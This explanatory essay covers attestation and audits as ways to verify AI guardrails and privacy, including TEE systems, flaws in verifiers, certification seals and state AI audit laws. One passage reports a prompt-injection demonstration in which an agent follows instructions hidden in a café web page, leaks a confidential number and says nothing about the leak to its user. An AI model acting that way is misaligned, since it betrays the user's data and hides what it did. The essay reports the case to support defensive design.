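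Even a verifier's result can be ambiguous. Project Veraison, an open-source verifier, grades evidence as "affirming", "warning" or "contraindicated", its worst grade. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, gave it evidence in which he had swapped the recorded outcome of an AI agent's action. Veraison gave the evidence an overall status of "contraindicated", but it scored the part that had failed at 33, which falls in the "warning" range. A client that read the overall status would refuse the evidence, while one that read the score might only display a warning.

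### When the proof is missing

A developer who wants to cheat can send no proof, and a client that shows the answer anyway gives no protection. Browser makers had this problem with revoked certificates. An authority revokes a certificate if, for example, thieves steal the certificate's key. For years, browsers asked the authority's server whether a certificate was still good and carried on if they got no reply. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared this check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because an attacker who controlled the connection could block the reply.

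A client fails closed if it refuses to continue when a check fails or a proof is missing. An AI client that did this today would refuse nearly every service, since few AI answers carry proofs. Browsers had the same problem when most websites still used HTTP, and their partial solution would also suit AI. A website can tell the browser to use only HTTPS for a set period, such as a year. During that time, the browser refuses unencrypted connections to the site and gives the user no option to continue. Browser makers also ship a list of such sites, which protects people on their first visit.

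An AI client could similarly remember that a service had promised a proof with every answer, and reject any of its answers that lacked one. Services that made no such promise would work as before, with no badge or warning. A bank or an app store could supply a list of services that must always provide proofs, so that a developer could not avoid the requirement by never making the promise.

If the software failed closed, users of a service with many harmless faults would lose a good answer each time one occurred. But the provider would then have a strong reason to fix the faults, whereas a warning leaves users to deal with them. The right response also depends on the stakes. Someone who asks what to do about a suspected poisoning may be better off with an unproven answer and a warning than with no answer. If the check fails when an agent is about to transfer $20,000, the software should block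 the transfer.

Shiina and colleagues show that software can enforce such a rule with little delay. Their system, CORDE, runs an AI agent in a TEE and records everything the agent sends out in a log that the user can inspect. CORDE sends data only after recording it in the log. When the researchers deliberately made the recording step fail, the system did not send the data. It also blocked traffic when the log was not the one the user expected. On 723 test tasks, recording data before sending it added 0.44% to the average time.

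### What Apple, WhatsApp and Brave check

In 2024 Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* described the system of the same name, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a software release in a public log can read it. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. A phone may therefore rely on a release for up to three months before outsiders can examine it. But the log entry commits Apple to that release, because Apple cannot remove the entry without detection.

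Apple also made it hard to target particular users with a compromised server. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and each request carries a one-time credential that does not identify the user, so Apple's routing software cannot steer one customer's requests to such a server. Every phone runs the same check, so a dishonest insider could not look for customers who never check, as a chatbot provider could if checking were left to users.

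Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers on 8 June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, whoever owns the data center. For the parts most able to leak data, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or compromised vendor should not be enough to undermine it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's.

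WhatsApp's Private Processing uses TEEs for AI features such as message summaries. Before connecting, the app compares the server's measurements with a ledger kept by a third party (Meta, 2025). Meta updates the base software every week, so an app with a fixed list of reference values would soon reject genuine servers. According to PPC Land, Meta publishes a list of revoked software every three hours, and the list's signatures expire after 24 hours. The app should therefore stop accepting a flawed release soon after Meta revokes it. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* that Meta was extending the system to its AI glasses in September 2026.

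Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, took a different approach with its AI assistant, Leo. Privacy Guides' *Brave Announces Verifiable and Transparent TEE Support in Leo* covered the launch in November 2025. The feature was available only in Nightly, the browser's testing version, and only for one model, DeepSeek V3.1, on servers run by the company NEAR AI. According to Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency*, in this first stage Brave did the verification itself and showed users the result with a green label. The menu listed the model as "Verifiably Private", but users had to trust Brave's result. Brave planned to move the check closer to users so that they could repeat it in their own browsers.

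That plan looks technically feasible. According to NEAR AI's *Unlock your most valuable data for AI with verifiable, hardware-enforced privacy*, any program can fetch the signed proofs from an address and then validate them through Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation services.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | WhatsApp's Private Processing | Brave's Leo, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the check? | The user's device | The WhatsApp app | Brave |
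| When? | Before sending the request | Before sending the request | Before the chat starts |
| What must the measurement match? | A release in Apple's public log | An entry in a third party's ledger | A specific version of NEAR AI's open-source server |
| Who makes the checker? | Apple | Meta | Brave |
| Who runs the AI servers? | Apple and Google | Meta | NEAR AI |

These systems mostly prove privacy and the identity of the software, not that answers are safe. If Apple's check passes, the user's request goes to software that Apple has listed publicly and designed to delete the data afterward, but the model can still give bad financial advice. *Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) describes an open-source system from TikTok that has the same limit, since its goals are privacy, anonymity and verifiability.

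Most of the engineering would carry over to safety, however. If the published software included a guardrail, the software's measurement would cover it, and the phone would need no new kind of check. Apple and WhatsApp are therefore good evidence that ordinary people can benefit from attestation without looking at it. They are weaker evidence that companies will use it for safety, because a company that wants people to send it private messages has to persuade them that it cannot read those messages, but may feel less pressure to prove that its filters ran.

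Privacy can also make safety harder to oversee, because if only the user can see an answer, nobody else can notice that it is dangerous. Shiina and colleagues mention a compromise from OpenAI, Private Safety Processing, in which software reviews private conversations and passes on only a limited set of safety signals. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, are skeptical of the privacy claims themselves.

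### When the checking software is wrong

Software can keep checking attestations when a person would lose interest, but a mistake in it affects every user at once. Meta had the security company Trail of Bits examine WhatsApp's Private Processing before its launch. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe.

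Several of the flaws would have let a bad server pass the check. The measurement left out some configuration data that the system loaded at startup, so a dishonest insider could have made it run extra code while the attestation remained valid. The app also accepted the firmware version the server reported instead of the one in the chip maker's signed certificate. Nothing in the attestations showed that they were recent, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have kept its attestation and keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and received users' messages indefinitely.

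Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones, giving its reasons. This is reassuring about WhatsApp but less so about unaudited systems, since Trail of Bits expects other developers to make the same mistakes. Careful users could not have protected themselves from these flaws, because their apps would have reported that the check passed.

Veraison had a similar freshness problem. For each session it issues a random number that the evidence should contain. Sokolov found that two of its modules, both for a type of security chip called a TPM, checked the signature and the measurement but not the number in the evidence, so an old proof passed. Veraison also copied the session's number into its result, which made it look as if the number had been checked. Three modules for other kinds of hardware did check it.

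Sokolov fixed the problem with one line of code and a short policy. The same evidence then passed in its original session and failed when he replayed it in a new one. He reported the problem in June 2026, and in July a contributor proposed a patch that makes the number available for comparison but does not include his policy. He tested on an emulated chip, and the two modules are examples for developers to build on, not a commercial service. But developers copy examples, so an omission like this can spread to systems whose users never see the original.

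The software being attested can also have flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in Apple's server setup program that let an attacker write files with full administrative rights. The researcher who found it used the test environment that Apple provides for finding such flaws, and Apple paid him $150,000. An iPhone can compare hashes to confirm which version of the software a server is running, but that version may still contain flaws, and finding this one took a skilled person.

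Trail of Bits recommends that developers test such systems with bad inputs to make sure they reject them. Tests for a proof-of-guardrail client would need to include old proofs, as well as the altered code, signatures and answers that Jin and colleagues tried. Mistakes in a shared checker are easier to fix than human carelessness, because a single update can correct them for everybody.

### Who controls the checker

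Suppose the ALICE chatbot's web page had a "verify" button that ran all the right tests. The company could later change the button's code so that it always displayed a green tick. It could even do this for a single customer, because a website can send different code to each visitor. An installed app is harder to alter secretly for one person, because the app store normally delivers the same version to everyone and researchers can keep copies and examine them. But if the company that runs the service also wrote the app, users still have to trust the company to check itself.

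Apple and Meta each ship both the service and the software that verifies it, so either could in principle ship an update that skips the check. Both have made doing so riskier with public logs and outside inspection. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of how it sets up its servers. Somebody who distrusts Apple entirely gains little from an Apple phone's check of an Apple server, since Apple's software can already read everything on the phone. The check is more useful against a rogue employee, an intruder or a later change of policy.

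A browser, operating system or independent app could separate the checker from the provider. Brave partly does this, because it checks servers that another company runs, but it also offers the assistant and so benefits when the label is green. Google, Microsoft and Apple make both browsers and AI assistants. Their browsers could independently check a small company's financial chatbot, but not their own assistants.

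A client can also send the evidence to a cloud company's verification service, which saves work but adds another party to trust. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls Microsoft's service a proprietary black box and argues that its customers rely on Microsoft's signature instead of testing the hardware's claim themselves. The paper's author works at Ritual, which builds on TEEs. Relying on Microsoft's signature seems acceptable when Microsoft has no stake in the result, and less so when it also runs the AI service.

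CORDE delegates part of the check to the provider. The user's software checks the attestation of the server's main processor, but not that of the graphics processor that runs the model. A program on the server checks the graphics processor and starts the model only if it passes. The provider is therefore checking its own hardware, but this is still better than a tick on the provider's website, because the user's software has checked the program's measurement, which would change if the provider removed the graphics test.

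The user then depends on whoever read that program's code and confirmed that it performs the test. Shiina and colleagues leave this review to users or trusted third parties. The public logs in all of these systems also depend on someone reviewing the code behind each entry. A domain owner can easily recognize an unauthorized certificate, but an entry in a software log is only a hash, and a genuine release may contain a bad guardrail. Automatic checking therefore relies on someone to approve the reference values, which is a job for auditors, researchers or regulators.

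### Agents that check other agents

AI agents increasingly use other AI services, and an agent can demand a proof from each of them. If an agent gets 200 answers during a task, checking all the proofs takes about one second of computing, while a person who spent 10 seconds on each would need 33 minutes. Agents can also switch providers with little effort. If enough of a provider's customers were agents that always checked, a provider that skipped the guardrail would quickly lose business, unless it could tell which customers were people and skip the guardrail only for them.

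Programs already check one another's attestations. In CORDE, the service that runs the model and the service that keeps the log do this before they exchange data. The log service also holds the key to saved conversations and releases it only to a model service with the right measurement.

Agents will also have to prove things about themselves. Sokolov considers an agent that moves money for its owner and keeps a signed record of its actions. A compromised agent could falsify that record, so he proposes that whoever receives it check whether the owner authorized the action and whether the agent was running on software in a known state. A bank's server could refuse a payment unless recent evidence confirmed both.

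An agent can ignore a warning even though it never gets tired. Anthropic's classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate throughout a session, but Anthropic designed it for that task. A general-purpose agent has a goal to complete and reads text that other people wrote. In a demonstration by Shiina and colleagues, a user gave an agent a confidential reference number and told it not to send the number to outside services. The agent's standing instructions also described tool results as untrusted data. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address first, and the agent followed it. The agent then gave the user the opening hours without mentioning the leak.

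This was a single demonstration with Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, with its reasoning mode turned off. It doesn't establish a failure rate, and stronger models may do better. But it shows that an agent can receive two clear warnings and still follow a web page's instructions. A service whose proof failed might exploit the same weakness by giving the agent an excuse and telling it to proceed.

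The safest design keeps the decision away from the language model. An ordinary program can check the proof and pass the other service's answer to the model only if the proof is valid. If the proof fails, no text can persuade the agent to use the answer, because the model never receives it. CORDE likewise leaves record-keeping to the surrounding program, so the model could request to send the secret but could not stop the program from recording the request first.

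The user could discover the leak by reading the record, but the record did not stop it. CORDE's agent made an average of 18.5 recorded requests per task in the main test, so someone who gave it ten such tasks a day would have about 185 records to read. Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider will not hide anything that users could detect, but this deters a provider only if someone is likely to look. The user's software can automatically confirm that the records are complete and unaltered, but deciding whether a request should have contained a secret takes judgment. A second agent could do some of that work. In the demonstration, an investigating agent correctly traced the leak to the café's web page, but only after the user had noticed the leak and asked for an investigation.

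## Auditors, researchers and regulators as checkers

Before software can check an answer against a list of approved guardrails, someone has to decide which guardrails to approve. Jin and colleagues expect most casual users to trust "the community judgment" on this, and hope that judgment will come from research, shared benchmarks and attempts to break the guardrails.

They turned to cryptography partly because a chatbot can work across several platforms, and there is no auditor that all the platforms trust. But they do not say who would speak for the community or settle its disagreements.

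### What an approver has to do

Before a guardrail's measurement can go on an approved list, someone has to

1. build the wrapper from its source code and confirm that it produces the measurement
2. read the code to make sure that every answer passes through the guardrail and that the private agent cannot switch it off
3. test the guardrail on examples and count its errors
4. decide whether that many errors is acceptable for a particular use.

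The first step is mechanical, and the next two take skill. The fourth also depends on what is at stake. Llama Guard 3, which caught 54% of the unsafe content in Jin's tests, might be good enough for a chatbot that discusses films but not for one that counsels teenagers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the same two questions for treaties between governments. An inspector might prove that a model scores below an agreed limit on a test of dangerous abilities, but determining whether that limit prevents the danger requires a separate analysis.

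The wrapper's code is public, so any researcher can do the first three steps without asking the developer. But nobody has to, and nobody may ever review an obscure guardrail.

### Testing a model in secret

Public code also helps a dishonest developer study the guardrail and evade it. *Attestable Audits*, from researchers at the University of Cambridge, keeps the test secret instead. It concerns tests of a whole model, where a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass. The developer has a secret too, the model's weights. Neither party has to show its secret to the other, because both send them in encrypted form to a TEE. The audit works like this:

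1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key, and signs a statement that the key belongs to that software.
3. The developer and the auditor check this statement, then use the key to send in the model and the test.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox and releases a single overall score.
5. It signs a certificate that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score, and publishes it in a transparency log.

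The developer never sees the questions, the auditor never sees the weights, and the cloud company that runs the machine sees neither. The certificate shows only that a model with a given hash got a certain score on a test with a given hash.

A user also needs to know that the model answering them is the one that was tested. When a session begins, a TEE downloads the certificate. The developer then loads the model into the TEE, which hashes it and shuts down if the hash does not match the certificate. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the response with a new signed statement, which covers the model's hash, the prompt, the response and the score. If the response is dangerous, the user can give this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

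The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they compressed to fit in memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Where the model ran | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| In the TEE, on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| On an ordinary processor without the TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| On a graphics processor without the TEE | 202 | $0.12 |

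Computation in the TEE takes about 48 times as long as on a graphics processor. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without the TEE. Users' conversations also run in a TEE, so the slowdown affects every answer, and a 300-token reply would take nearly three minutes. The researchers expect graphics processors with built-in TEEs to reduce the slowdown to as little as five times.

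A valid certificate may mean little, as the prototype's results on one benchmark show. The model gave toxic responses to 12 of 500 prompts, or 2.4%. With so few failures, the true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.1%. The system also lets a developer audit a compressed copy of a model and then serve the full version. The two versions scored about the same on the toxicity test, but they scored 51.4% and 58.9% on a general knowledge test, so a compressed copy is not always a good substitute for the full model.

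Users can't judge the test either, because they see only its hash. A certificate based on 500 easy questions would be as valid as one based on 500 hard ones. The certificate would also stay valid if the ALICE company told the model to exaggerate, as would a proof of the model's identity.

The researchers suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which result to believe instead of depending on one maker. But each extra platform is another place where the weights or the questions could leak.

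### How approvals go out of date

A certificate stops working when the developer changes the model. But if the test questions leak, or researchers find a new way to get dangerous answers out of the model, the old certificate still passes every check. The model did get that score, but the score is no longer useful evidence. The certificate also stays in the log, so the approver has to set an expiry date or publish a list of withdrawn certificates for the user's software to check, much as Meta does for WhatsApp.

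Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion from an audit of a whole company may become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust their models and the software around them. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them fails. An attestation can enforce one of these assumptions, that the software has not changed, but it can't detect changes in the company itself, such as the dismissal of half its safety team.

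Reviews would be much faster if an approver accepted a test once and let the developer rerun it on each new version. The prototype would take about 19 hours and cost about $7 to write all 500 responses in the toxicity test if each were the maximum length allowed. A large commercial model would cost more, but the result could still arrive long before an annual audit. But a developer who could rerun a secret test without limit might keep adjusting the model until the score improved, without making it safer in any other way. The approver would need to limit the reruns or keep replacing the questions.

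### When a seal attracts the wrong websites

Web users have relied on paid approvers before. From the late 1990s, companies could buy a seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnLine to show visitors that they respected their privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether websites with these seals deserved more trust. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up to websites with a fresh email address for each form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. (Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

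| Among about half a million popular websites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A seal is good news about a website only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. If s means that a site has the seal and t that it is trustworthy, Bayes' rule gives the condition

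P(s | t) > P(s | not t).

Based on Edelman's counts, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. Most certified sites were trustworthy, but a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

Economists call this adverse selection. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. An unknown site that sends junk mail gains much more, so it has more reason to apply if both can get the seal by paying a fee and describing their own practices. The problem seems to have grown as TRUSTe did. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. He had to judge the earlier members by how they behaved later. The first members included reputable companies, and later members could benefit from their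 reputation.

In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. This may be true and is compatible with Edelman's findings, because TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor looked for different things. A company could correct its privacy policy and still send its customers too much email. Signing up to one certified site brought 485 messages a week. TRUSTe's members also did worse when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which helps address the possibility that complex sites are more likely both to buy seals and to fail automated tests.

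### Who pays, who is liable and who can revoke

TRUSTe charged the websites it certified up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from those it refused. TRUSTe told visitors in its terms not to rely on its certifications, so it had little to fear from a mistake. Edelman found a report of only two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints after January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

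The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 under the final settlement (FTC, 2015), or less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped.

BBBOnLine investigated applicants more thoroughly, and its members seem to have been more trustworthy, though with only three untrustworthy sites the difference could be due to chance. But it had issued only 631 privacy seals, had a backlog of applications, and eventually stopped accepting new applicants. A list of approved guardrails could face the same tradeoff between thorough reviews and quick ones.

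Attestation would have prevented some of TRUSTe's failures. If browsers had checked an expiry date on each approval, the seal would have disappeared when TRUSTe skipped a review. But attestation would not have raised TRUSTe's standards, since even a useless guardrail can have a valid proof. A strong guardrail separates honest developers from dishonest ones, because it interferes with a fraudster's sales pitch much more than with honest advice. So the badge is informative only if approvers refuse weak guardrails.

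### Do labels change what people choose?

The commission said that "Seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers" when it announced the TRUSTe settlement in 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Some evidence from online shopping supports this. Edelman cites a study of price-comparison sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. He adds that websites can easily measure their sales with and without a seal, and that hundreds kept renewing their seals.

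The evidence for AI products is weaker and less encouraging. In the robo-adviser experiment by Tausch and colleagues, an agency's certificate made little difference, but each person saw only one adviser. A label might matter more to someone choosing between two similar products, only one of which has it.

Voluntary labels could fail whether or not customers pay attention to them. If customers ignore the labels, a developer has no commercial reason to pay for a strict review. If customers respond to them, the developers with the most to hide will also want labels, and a certifier that needs their fees may certify them anyway. A law can solve the first problem by making the review compulsory, but it still has to keep the reviewers strict.

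### What the law requires

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the law as a move from asking companies to describe how they manage risks to making them show that their processes work.

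The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version from before final passage, applies in full to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

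The audits test each company against its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). The Act lists the subjects a plan must cover, so a company can't leave out a difficult one, but it can promise relatively little and still pass the audit.

This law would not help an ALICE customer. A small company that sells stock tips is far below the revenue threshold, and the Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Even for a large developer, the Act does not require the audit report to include a measurement that an app could compare with the software that produced an answer.

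California has begun by regulating AI auditors. Lawmakers deliberately left compulsory audits out of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. In September 2026 the governor signed two more bills. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explains that one gives a state agency until January 2028 to start setting up a system for choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations", with working groups to identify standards. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

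Under an early version of SB 813, if someone sued a certified developer over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This presumption would have made certification more attractive, but it would also have given developers another reason to look for a lenient certifier. The final law's summary contains no such rule.

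New York's law included annual audits when the governor signed it, but later amendments seem to have removed them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in either New York or California. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study how to license auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that the main federal risk framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is voluntary.

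The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. But for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the company does this assessment itself. Outside bodies mainly assess products that already needed outside testing, such as medical devices, and some biometric systems. The Act also requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. This disclosure reaches consumers directly, but it doesn't cover whether a guardrail ran.

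| Check | What it covers | Who mainly uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Whether a large developer follows its plan for catastrophic risks | State officials, with a redacted report for the public |
| California register | Who may audit compliance with state law | Regulators and companies that hire auditors |
| EU conformity assessment | Whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | Regulators and business customers |
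| EU chatbot disclosure | Whether users know they are talking to a machine | Consumers |
| Frontier AI auditing (proposed) | A leading developer's safety and security as a whole | Boards, regulators, investors, insurers and large customers |
| Attestable audit (prototype) | One model's score on one test | Regulators and users' software |

Most of these checks serve institutions. Consumers may still benefit if, for example, an insurer charges a careless developer more or a hospital refuses to buy its product. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defense. But a company that sells a cheap chatbot directly to the public may have no institutional customers and no insurance.

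### The case against relying on auditors

Developers might capture their auditors, as websites seem to have captured TRUSTe. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a more agreeable one the following year. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to prevent this, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Some of the contributors work for organizations that test or insure AI systems and might gain business from such a scheme, but these proposals would restrict auditors as well as create work for them.

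The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors also have reputations to protect, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. That case only partly supports the argument, because the punishment came too late to protect Enron's investors. TRUSTe, by contrast, continued operating for years after Edelman's findings.

If an approver accepts a bad open guardrail, any researcher can repeat the tests and publish the results, much as Edelman did for websites. Outsiders can't repeat a test whose questions are secret. An approver could therefore use public tests so that outsiders can check its decisions, and secret tests so that developers can't prepare for them.

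Even an honest auditor may fail to detect a company that is determined to lie. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out serious deception only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues say the first level matches the best current practice and the top two are not yet feasible. Unless methods improve quickly, the first Illinois audits will probably catch careless companies more reliably than deceitful ones.

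Audits also cost money and take time that developers may not want to spend before releasing an update. When many services use the same guardrail, one review covers all of them, so they can share much of the cost. *Attestable Audits* adds that automated tests could move the expense from regulators with small budgets to developers. A large company could bear that expense more easily than a hobbyist with a free bot, who would probably have to use a guardrail that someone else had already had reviewed.

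Business groups worry about conflicting rules. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills because national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills. The Illinois Act could reduce conflict with federal rules because it would let a developer comply by following a federal law with equally strict audits, if the state designates one.

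The lack of an auditor that everyone trusts may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Browser makers have never agreed on a single list of certificate authorities, and each keeps its own. An AI app could likewise accept several approvers of guardrails, but how it combines their decisions matters a great deal. As an invented example, suppose each of three approvers wrongly accepts a bad guardrail 10% of the time, independently of the others. If the app requires only one approval, a developer can apply to all three, and a bad guardrail gets through about 27% of the time. If the app requires two approvals, the figure falls to about 3%.

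Requiring two approvals would also delay good guardrails and keep some out. The approvers' mistakes would not really be independent if they all used the same benchmark. Few users could choose the approvers or the rule, so whoever makes the app, browser or operating system would usually choose for them.
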